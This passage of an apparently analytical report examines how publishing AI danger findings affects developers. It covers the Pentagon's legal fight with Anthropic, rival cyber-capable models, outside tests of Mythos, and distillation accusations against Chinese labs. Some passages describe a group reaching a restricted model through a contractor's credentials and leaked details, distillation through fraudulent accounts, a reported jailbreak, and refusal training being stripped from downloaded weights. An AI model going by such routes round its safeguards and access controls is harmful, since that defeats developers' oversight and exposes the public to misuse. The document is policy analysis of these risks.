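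Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will keep needing new versions. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and thought it required deliberate deception. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

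Lin and Katsas disagreed about whether the Pentagon was punishing speech or rejecting a contract term. Neither attributed the designation to a finding about a dangerous capability.

Lin's account of the motive fits the tone of the original announcements better. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and his attempt to stop contractors from dealing with it at all went far beyond protecting military systems. But Katsas has a good argument about the cause, since Anthropic had talked about AI safety for years without losing the Pentagon's business, and the break came when it refused the new term.

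Katsas's reading of the statute could affect other developers' safeguards, because refusal training also changes a model so that it will not perform certain functions. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas on the fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing tasks the Pentagon considered "contractually authorized and necessary". If a model's biological or cyber safeguards blocked such a task, officials might make the same argument, and they could cite the developer's own system card as evidence that the safeguard existed. Nobody has yet used the statute this way.

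Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

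For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Civilian agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers. Anthropic's lawyer said in July that most agencies were still working with the company and that he knew of none that had cancelled a contract since Lin first blocked the ban in March.

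### Officials still wanted Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five weeks after Trump's order. On April 17 Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House about working together on the model. Lin cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it, while the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies to use it.

Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that by June agencies were eager to use Mythos but had no guidance from the White House on whether they could. Later that month, while the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's newest models were in force, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. In *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, DiMolfetta (2026) attributed the loss to White House restrictions.

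Lin treated the talks about Mythos as evidence that officials did not really think Anthropic would sabotage its models. The talks also show that an alarming finding can attract government customers. The NSA has reason to want a model that is reported to be unusually good at hacking. Findings about biological weapons probably don't have the same effect, since few agencies would want a model because it could help make such weapons.

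### Testing for federal buyers

GSA's AI platform, USAi, lets federal agencies try out and use AI tools from several companies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* also describes it as a "centralized procurement toolbox". In March 2026, weeks after suspending Claude on USAi, GSA agreed with CAISI to develop better ways of testing models for the platform.

CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI will also help write guidelines for assessing models before agencies deploy them, and help build tools for measuring their performance afterwards. The tests will cover security, reliability and how well a model does an agency's particular work. GSA says this will help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

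The announcements describe guidance and measurements but set no minimum score that a model must reach before an agency can buy it, so testing is not yet a condition of sale. A good score would not have protected Anthropic in February, when GSA acted on the President's order.

If GSA sets a minimum, a developer would gain little by leaving a bad result out of its system card, because CAISI could find the problem itself. Developers would also have more reason to build safeguards that stop attackers but don't obstruct officials' legitimate work, as safeguards did at the CDC.

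### Whether candour has cost a developer a sale

Governments rejected DeepSeek because it was Chinese and they did not trust it with their data. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic because the company would not accept a contract term, and perhaps also because it argued in public. Neither company lost government customers for publishing a candid test result.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with a "High" cyber rating. About three weeks later, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI, so its published warning had not disqualified it.

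The Anthropic case could still make developers more reluctant to speak. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened to chill professional debate about AI's risks. Publishing test results is usually separate from a dispute with a customer, but the two can overlap. Amodei relied on Anthropic's knowledge of Claude's failures when he told the Pentagon that the model was not ready for autonomous weapons, and that warning was part of the dispute that lost Anthropic the contract. Claude's hacking skills, by contrast, made officials want it more.

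## How competitors use each other's findings

OpenAI released a competing product within a week of Anthropic's April warning about Mythos Preview. Security companies tried to show that much cheaper models could do the same work. Critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of talking about danger to attract customers and to shape regulation in their favour.

### Altman's criticism and OpenAI's own limits

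OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber on April 14, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could also search compiled software for malware and flaws. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* reports that OpenAI at first offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

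Later that month, in the Core Memory podcast interview *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Neowin also reported his April 30 announcement on X that OpenAI would soon start giving another restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders". The limited preview opened on May 7.

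OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.4-Cyber when Altman mocked Anthropic's caution, so its later restrictions were not a change of course. The two companies also restricted different things. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview itself from the public, whereas OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available with safeguards and restricted only the versions that refuse less.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three versions of the model respond to a request to write a working exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit but won't run it against a live system, and GPT-5.5-Cyber will do both. OpenAI wrote that it intended the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not significantly more capable.

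Altman could believe, without contradicting himself, that Anthropic had been too dramatic and that a permissive hacking model should go only to vetted users. His criticism was weaker as a claim that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since OpenAI was vetting users because it also feared misuse. By September OpenAI was publishing warnings at least as stark as Anthropic's, including its "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra.

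This kind of ridicule mostly hurts the first company to warn, because nobody else yet has a comparable model that could confirm the danger. Companies therefore have a reason to let a rival warn first. OpenAI still reported a severe result five months later, when such warnings had become normal.

### How close GPT-5.5 came to Mythos

Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber who described it as roughly equal to Mythos. UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to take over. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, though other accounts give one. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three. With so few attempts, that difference is almost no evidence of which model is better.

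The gap widened when UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. But if the two models were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about a quarter of such comparisons. Results on the institute's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence for Mythos, because the newer version took over the network in three of ten attempts and no model had done so before.

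UK AISI's shorter tasks were too easy to show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was stronger. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too. OpenAI could fairly say that GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos, but UK AISI's results do not support a claim that it had caught up.

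OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. A lead of under two points on known flaws does not show which model is better at finding new ones, the skill that had made Mythos alarming.

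The evidence for Chinese models is more limited. UK AISI judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older and much weaker than Mythos. The institute cautioned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. One of the stronger claims for a Chinese model came from Anthropic, which reported in June, while trying to get Fable 5 back online, that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable in Amazon's tests. Because it was under restriction, Anthropic had a reason to publicise how well its rivals performed.

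Customers cannot compare models' hacking skills unless developers publish test results, so competition over these skills encourages developers to test thoroughly and report high scores. But it also encourages them to choose tests on which their models lead and gives them little reason to publish how well their safeguards work.

### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE, which runs an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, challenged Anthropic within two days of the April announcement. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of what Anthropic had shown. AISLE extracted the relevant code for the flaws Anthropic had described and asked other models to assess it. The models had no tools and could not run the code.

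All eight models found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, where a program copied data from the network without checking that it would fit. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder to find. One small open model, GPT-OSS-120b, explained it fully and proposed essentially the same repair that OpenBSD had made, but another, Qwen3 32B, wrongly described the code as "robust".

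After AISLE published, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested several models three times on each version of the code. GPT-OSS-120b answered correctly every time, but GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called the repaired code vulnerable in all three runs.

This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result considerably, because a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored just as well. Most of the models had also correctly calculated how much space the program had left, so they were not just guessing. But a tool that raises false alarms on safe code is of little use to the volunteers who maintain that code. Fort himself wrote that a flood of false reports had ended the bug bounty programme of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

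A more basic objection is that AISLE pointed the models at the flawed code. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files, and most of the work is knowing where to look. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep tried to measure how much this matters, using a flaw that Mythos had found. No model that Semgrep tried found the flaw when given the whole file. When given only the function that contained it (a short, self-contained piece of the program), the models came closer, but none found it reliably. Semgrep wrote that a model can find the flaw reliably if the prompt also describes how the flaw works, and that AISLE had done this.

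Fort had acknowledged most of this. He listed the isolated code and the hints as limits of his test, and wrote that the results were an upper bound on what the models could do alone. He replied that a well-designed search system narrows the code down before asking a model to judge it, as Anthropic's did. That is only partly true, because Anthropic's system gave each copy of the model a whole file, and Semgrep's models failed at that stage.

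The test also covered only part of an attack. Mythos Preview had written a FreeBSD exploit that was too large for one network request, so it split the exploit across 15. None of the smaller models proposed this. Some proposed other solutions that looked plausible, but AISLE did not test them.

AISLE has better evidence from its working product. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching there, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. This shows that another system could find flaws Mythos had missed, but small models may not have been responsible, since AISLE uses a range of models and has used Anthropic's.

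It would be fairer to compare Mythos with small models doing the same task. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on the OpenBSD search. AISLE could spend the same amount to have small models search all of OpenBSD without hints, then publish every false alarm along with the real flaws.

AISLE and Semgrep both had something to gain from their conclusions. AISLE argued that the system around a model matters more than the model, and it sells such a system. Semgrep sells security software, and OpenAI had named it as a partner in its trusted access programme. Still, AISLE published its full transcripts and tested Brower's objection when he raised it, so outsiders could see where its claim was weak. Anthropic could not yet be as open about most of the flaws Mythos had found, because the makers of the affected software had not fixed them.

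### Whether a danger warning is also an advertisement

A more general form of Altman's complaint also applies to OpenAI. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, points out that AI companies need investors and customers to believe in an extremely powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end humanity. He adds that a technology capable of wiping out civilization would surely be able to handle routine work such as email.

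Anthropic has come close to proving his point. In July it ran a commercial about asking hard questions about AI. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) interpreted the commercial as a reference to human extinction. On May 29, after the Mythos warning, Fortune reported that Anthropic had reached a record valuation of $965 billion and was promising that Mythos was coming soon. Investors had many other reasons to value the company highly, so the timing does not prove that the warning raised the valuation.

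Anthropic gave up less than it first appeared to by restricting Mythos Preview, which weakens the usual reply that a company trying to make money would have sold the model to everyone. It did give up sales, and it offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage. But organisations lobbied it for access over two months, and by early June it had admitted more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). It then released Fable 5 to the public. Axios concluded that selective access let both Anthropic and OpenAI limit dangerous abilities and still make money from them.

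Anthropic may also have been unable to serve many more customers. *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, an online summary, cites a Financial Times report that a shortage of computing power delayed the wider release. If that report is right, Anthropic could not have made some of the sales it gave up.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes a stronger argument for the companies' sincerity. Alexander notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the risk from superintelligent AI in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Independent researchers are worried too. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Some people have also given up a lot of money to warn about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher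 who resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought it was "gambling with our lives", probably forfeited millions of dollars in shares.

Alexander offers good evidence against the claim that executives invented the danger to raise their share price. That evidence does not refute Serazio, who accepts that the risks may be real and says the warnings sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. It also does not show that a particular finding is accurate, because someone who sincerely fears extinction in the long run can still exaggerate what this year's model can do.

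Outside tests are a better way to judge whether a company is exaggerating than its motives are. UK AISI's results largely supported the April warning, although they showed a smaller jump than Anthropic's most striking comparison. Anthropic also publishes results that make poor advertising. It told customers that Opus 5.5, without extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its comparison.

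Developers still have a reason to overstate their warnings, because a warning also serves as advertising. The temptation is greatest with figures that nobody can check yet, such as Anthropic's April total of serious flaws, which was partly extrapolated.

### Whether developers publicise danger to burden smaller rivals

Some critics suspect that these warnings are really aimed at lawmakers. They accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means gaining influence over the rules for their own industry and using it to keep competitors out. Alexander, who rejects the idea, summarizes it fairly: if AI is dangerous, the government might trust only a few large, politically connected companies to build it, and ban everyone else.

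Reviewing models before release can favour large companies even if no one is dishonest, because it takes money and time that they can spare more easily than start-ups. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that the secrecy of the White House framework adds to the advantage of the few companies that have seen it. Merchant's *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) argues that the focus on extinction positions Anthropic and OpenAI to maximize their profits.

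The companies want a say in the rules. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst 2026) describes press reports from October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They reportedly thought that no regulation could pass at the time, and were educating members of Congress to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it treated none as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Every large industry lobbies this way, however, and the reports do not show whether the companies would ask for rules that hurt smaller rivals.

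Amodei had rejected accusations about his motives before. Fortune reported that he vehemently denied what Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said about him on a podcast in July 2025. Huang had a financial interest in the matter, since Nvidia earns more when more companies train models.

Alexander's best evidence here is from 2017, when Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, feared an arms race between AI companies and hired an adviser, Page Hedley, to work on the problem. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually coordinate with an international body. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. So Amodei supported cooperation when his employer saw no commercial advantage in it. But a coalition of leading companies that works closely with governments is also much like what the critics fear, and it could shut out newcomers even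 if its founders meant well.

Who has to pay to comply with the rules matters more here than good intentions. So far the laws mostly spare small companies. The state laws impose their fullest duties only on developers with large revenues, and the White House framework exempts open models. Developers also disagree about what the law should be. In April, Fortune described Illinois's attempt to assign liability for AI catastrophes as a "battleground" between OpenAI and Anthropic.

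The accusation of regulatory capture would become much more serious if Congress required approval before release, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would for advanced models. A new company that had nearly caught up with the leaders might then have to wait for permission while the leaders' models were already on sale. The accusation would also be stronger if a large developer supported such a rule for open models or asked for an exemption for its own models.

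A developer that wants strict regulation has some reason to make its findings sound alarming. The state laws partly counteract this incentive, because a company that rates its own model as more dangerous can take on more duties under its own framework. For example, the Midas Project based a legal complaint against OpenAI on the company's "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What OpenAI gained while Anthropic was restricted

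When OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22, Anthropic had been under export controls for ten days. Mythos 5, which OpenAI had narrowly beaten on CyberGym, was offline. OpenAI also announced wider partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Access to Mythos had been a major topic at the G7 summit the week before, and OpenAI could now offer foreign organisations an alternative.

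The restriction followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, and OpenAI had not caused it. Still, a rival could learn from this that a report about a competitor's safeguards can get that competitor's product taken off the market.

OpenAI lost its advantage within days, when it limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, reportedly because that model was also "Mythos-like". A developer that advertises its model as equal to a restricted one may face the same restrictions.

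A developer has reasons both to publish and to withhold findings about its model's cyber capabilities. Customers pay for a model that finds software flaws, so hiding that skill would cost sales, but if publishing led to restrictions on the model, those sales would go to a rival. Publishing a finding about biological weapons brings little commercial benefit, and a developer that responds to one with strict safeguards may lose biologists who use its model to a competitor that reported less.

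## What adversaries can learn and what they have tried

Hostile governments and criminals can read the same findings as a developer's competitors. They can learn that a capability exists, why a particular model is worth seeking out, or how to do something harmful. System cards contain a lot of information about what models can do, some about which model to choose, and very little about how to cause harm.

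### What a finding is worth to an attacker

News that an AI capability is possible is most useful when it is surprising, as it was with Mythos Preview in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* notes that Anthropic attributed some of the model's hacking skills to general improvements rather than deliberate training. This would interest a foreign laboratory because it suggests that any developer whose models keep getting better at programming will eventually have one that is good at hacking. Later findings revealed less. By September, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", anyone following the field already knew that models could break into software.

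Cards also help an attacker choose which model to misuse. They compare the model with others and sometimes indicate where its safeguards are weakest. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, for example, indicates that they are weakest when the model works as an agent. But an attacker can learn much of this from public leaderboards or by trying the models, and may not want the strongest one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two open-weight models. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a criminal with modest aims might still prefer it because no company can monitor a downloaded copy or cut off access to it.

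Nobody can learn how to carry out an attack from a test score or a threshold verdict. In Anthropic's April post, Carlini and colleagues revealed more than a card usually does by outlining how they had set the model to work, but the outline was short and of little use to anyone without a comparable model. Chinese analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained, in comments that ChinaTalk translated, that companies outside Project Glasswing could get neither the details of the flaws Mythos had found nor guidance on repairing them.

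### The group that reached Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They still had access two weeks later. Bloomberg's anonymous source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), so there is little doubt that the group gained access.

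Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how a group gained access to the model. Bloomberg's source had worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and still had permission to use some of them. The group then guessed where the new model was, using details leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

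The claim that the group did no harm is less certain because it comes from the same source. That person said the members had not given the model any hacking tasks and had built simple websites with it, partly to avoid detection.

Anthropic's warning probably did not attract the group, whose hobby is hunting for unreleased models. The source said the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, recalls that Fortune had reported the model's existence before April 7, after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database. The group may have learned from the announcement that the model was now running outside the company, but it would have learned this from any product launch.

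David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and the group had a contractor's credentials, which a foreign spy would first have to obtain. He argued more convincingly that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access.

### Suspected Chinese access

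The claim that China obtained Mythos has much less evidence behind it. Albergotti cited one anonymous source who linked suspected Chinese access to the June export-control order, but wrote that it was unclear which organisation had used the model, how it had got access and how the White House had found out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) treated the report as unconfirmed.

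Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access with it, but someone in China could still have used the model. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimated a roughly 20% chance that an entity with real links to China had obtained meaningful access. It considered whether the suspicion concerned SK Telecom, a South Korean partner in Project Glasswing, but thought it highly questionable to call that company China-linked. Nobody can say whether a published finding attracted such a group, because neither the group nor the date of any access is known.

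An open request for access is better documented. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore, and the company refused, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had organised the meeting as an unofficial dialogue. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

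Anthropic's publicity very plausibly prompted this attempt, since the representative asked for a restricted model that outsiders knew about mainly from the company's announcement. But the attempt was a request rather than a theft, and China had defensive reasons to want a model that had found flaws in software its banks and utilities use.

### The distillation accusations

American companies and officials have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers. They made several of these accusations in 2026.

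| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| April | White House | Foreign entities, mainly in China | "Industrial-scale" campaigns |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million queries |
| September | NSA, FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA | The four companies above, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges |

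Chinese researchers train models on the output of American ones, and some describe doing so in their own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The practice is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems.

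The accusations of fraud are harder to check because outsiders cannot examine the underlying records. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it identified the three developers from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

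The September advisory stated that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the government had directed them.

China's Commerce Ministry had already rejected such accusations in July, saying they lacked "any actual evidence", according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. In September it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In private,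 however, Chinese officials told the Americans at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a US official cited by Reuters.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

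Published findings about dangerous capabilities probably didn't prompt these campaigns. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, long before Mythos. Anthropic's February accusation also came before its April warning. According to Anthropic, the three companies wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, programming and using software tools, which are worth copying whether or not a system card describes them as dangerous. A product launch was enough to attract MiniMax, which redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

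The case of Fable 5 is less clear. The US agencies say Moonshot used Fable's answers to train Kimi K3, released on July 16. Because of the export controls, Fable had by then been available to the public for less than three weeks in total. Moonshot could have used it for a late round of training but hardly for most of the work on K3. Anthropic's warnings may have made Fable more attractive, but it was also Anthropic's best public model, and the agencies say Moonshot had been extracting data from American models since at least mid-2025.

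Distillation could still spread a dangerous ability that nobody set out to copy. If general improvements made Mythos good at hacking, a developer that copies Claude's programming skills may also get some of the hacking skill. Fable's safeguards offer partial protection, because a distiller can't learn from exploits the model refuses to write. But the safeguards can't block ordinary programming questions without ruining the product.

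### How China responded to Mythos

Chinese technology media mostly believed Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities. ChinaTalk found few writers who openly doubted them and describes the mood as slightly grudging respect. GeekPark, which covers start-ups, ran a column defending the decision to withhold the model. A sister publication, Founder Park, was more cynical and imagined Anthropic collecting protection money from companies that wanted safety. It also argued that if leading developers stopped selling their best models, companies further behind could no longer distil those models or even find out how they solved problems.

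A Chinese security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told the outlet X.PIN that the published flaws were not yet the kind that would empty people's payment accounts. Wen'an was more worried that such models would let people with little skill carry out attacks, and so thought it sensible to let large companies check their systems first.

The IDC analysts expected attacks on China to become more efficient, more varied and harder to detect. Chinese banks, energy companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws, but only Glasswing's partners could use the model to search it. Chinese users can install a fix once the software maker publishes it, but until then American companies may know about flaws in a Chinese hospital's systems that the hospital is unaware of.

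By August, Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon and resented being denied access for ordinary purposes, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They were drafting possible responses in case Washington acted first, including imposing sanctions and adding American AI companies to a restricted list. Anthropic has no business in China, so a penalty against it would be mostly symbolic.

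Z.ai, one of the leading Chinese developers, responded much as Anthropic had. On August 14 it warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This warning was more useful to criminals than Anthropic's, because criminals learned from it that they could soon download a capable model. UK AISI notes that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training, so two weeks of work on safeguards may not have made much difference.

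### How long secrecy could protect a capability

On October 16, 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber abilities by six to seven months. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, matched the scores closed models had reached that much earlier. UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In May Epoch AI had put the lag in general ability at four months, so hacking skills seem to reach open-weight models somewhat more slowly than other skills do.

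If open-weight models catch up at the rate Epoch AI estimates, anyone will be able to download a model as good as Mythos Preview in October or November, six to seven months after its announcement. This is only a rough guide, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump that open-weight models may take longer to match. The gap between open-weight and closed models was also wider on UK AISI's simulated networks than on its short tasks. Neither estimate covers biology.

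These months show how long a company can keep a capability scarce by restricting the model. Keeping quiet about the capability would have achieved much less. Fortune had reported the model's existence before the announcement, and by the end of April OpenAI had a model that was nearly as capable. Other developers test their own models for hacking skills, as Z.ai did, and would have noticed the same abilities without Anthropic's help. Silence in April might have kept other leading developers from learning about the capability for a few weeks, but it would probably have done little to slow the open-weight models.

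The lag also overstates how long a restriction protects against a well-funded government. Such a government could bribe an employee of a Glasswing partner, steal the weights, or use a public model through resellers, as Anthropic says Chinese companies have done. It might also have its own unreleased models, which would not appear on Epoch AI's index.

Anthropic used the six months for repairs, but quiet repairs would have reached only the organisations it chose to tell. This weighs against the reasonable argument that six months is a long time in computer security and that the United States and its allies should have used it quietly.

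### What defenders gained

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said in April that it had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in the browser. US agencies used the model on their own networks, and an official confirmed in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that it had found weaknesses there. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing on June 11, saying the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the NSA, which declined to comment. Warner's remark probably did more to interest foreign spies in the model than anything in a system card, since it identified which targets the model could defeat.

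Mozilla and the agencies benefited from having the model, and Anthropic could have given it to them in secret. Publication mattered more to people who didn't have the model. On June 22 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. They warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. If so, a small hospital or utility that would never join Project Glasswing still needed to know about these abilities before attackers had the models.

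Defenders probably gained more than attackers from the April warning. Anthropic disclosed that a model could find and exploit flaws on a large scale, but withheld nearly all the unfixed flaws. Attackers would soon have learned about this ability anyway, and without the warning many defenders would not have spent money on protecting themselves against it.

The balance of benefit and risk from publishing is less favourable when a developer identifies a weak safeguard in a model already on sale. Customers can add protection, but attackers can use the information the same day. With biological weapons, a public warning can help governments justify stronger screening of DNA orders or better disease surveillance, but these take years to build, and people's vulnerability to disease can't be patched like software. A developer can give governments most of that benefit by publishing its overall conclusion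 and the strength of its evidence, while sharing details of the hazardous tasks only with officials and vetted reviewers.

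## When a developer gains by testing or reporting less

A developer can lose customers or face restrictions on its model because of a published finding, which gives it a reason to withhold its worst results. The economists who first modelled disclosure nevertheless predicted that a company would publish even bad results, because buyers would suspect something worse if it stayed silent.

### Why silence should count as bad news

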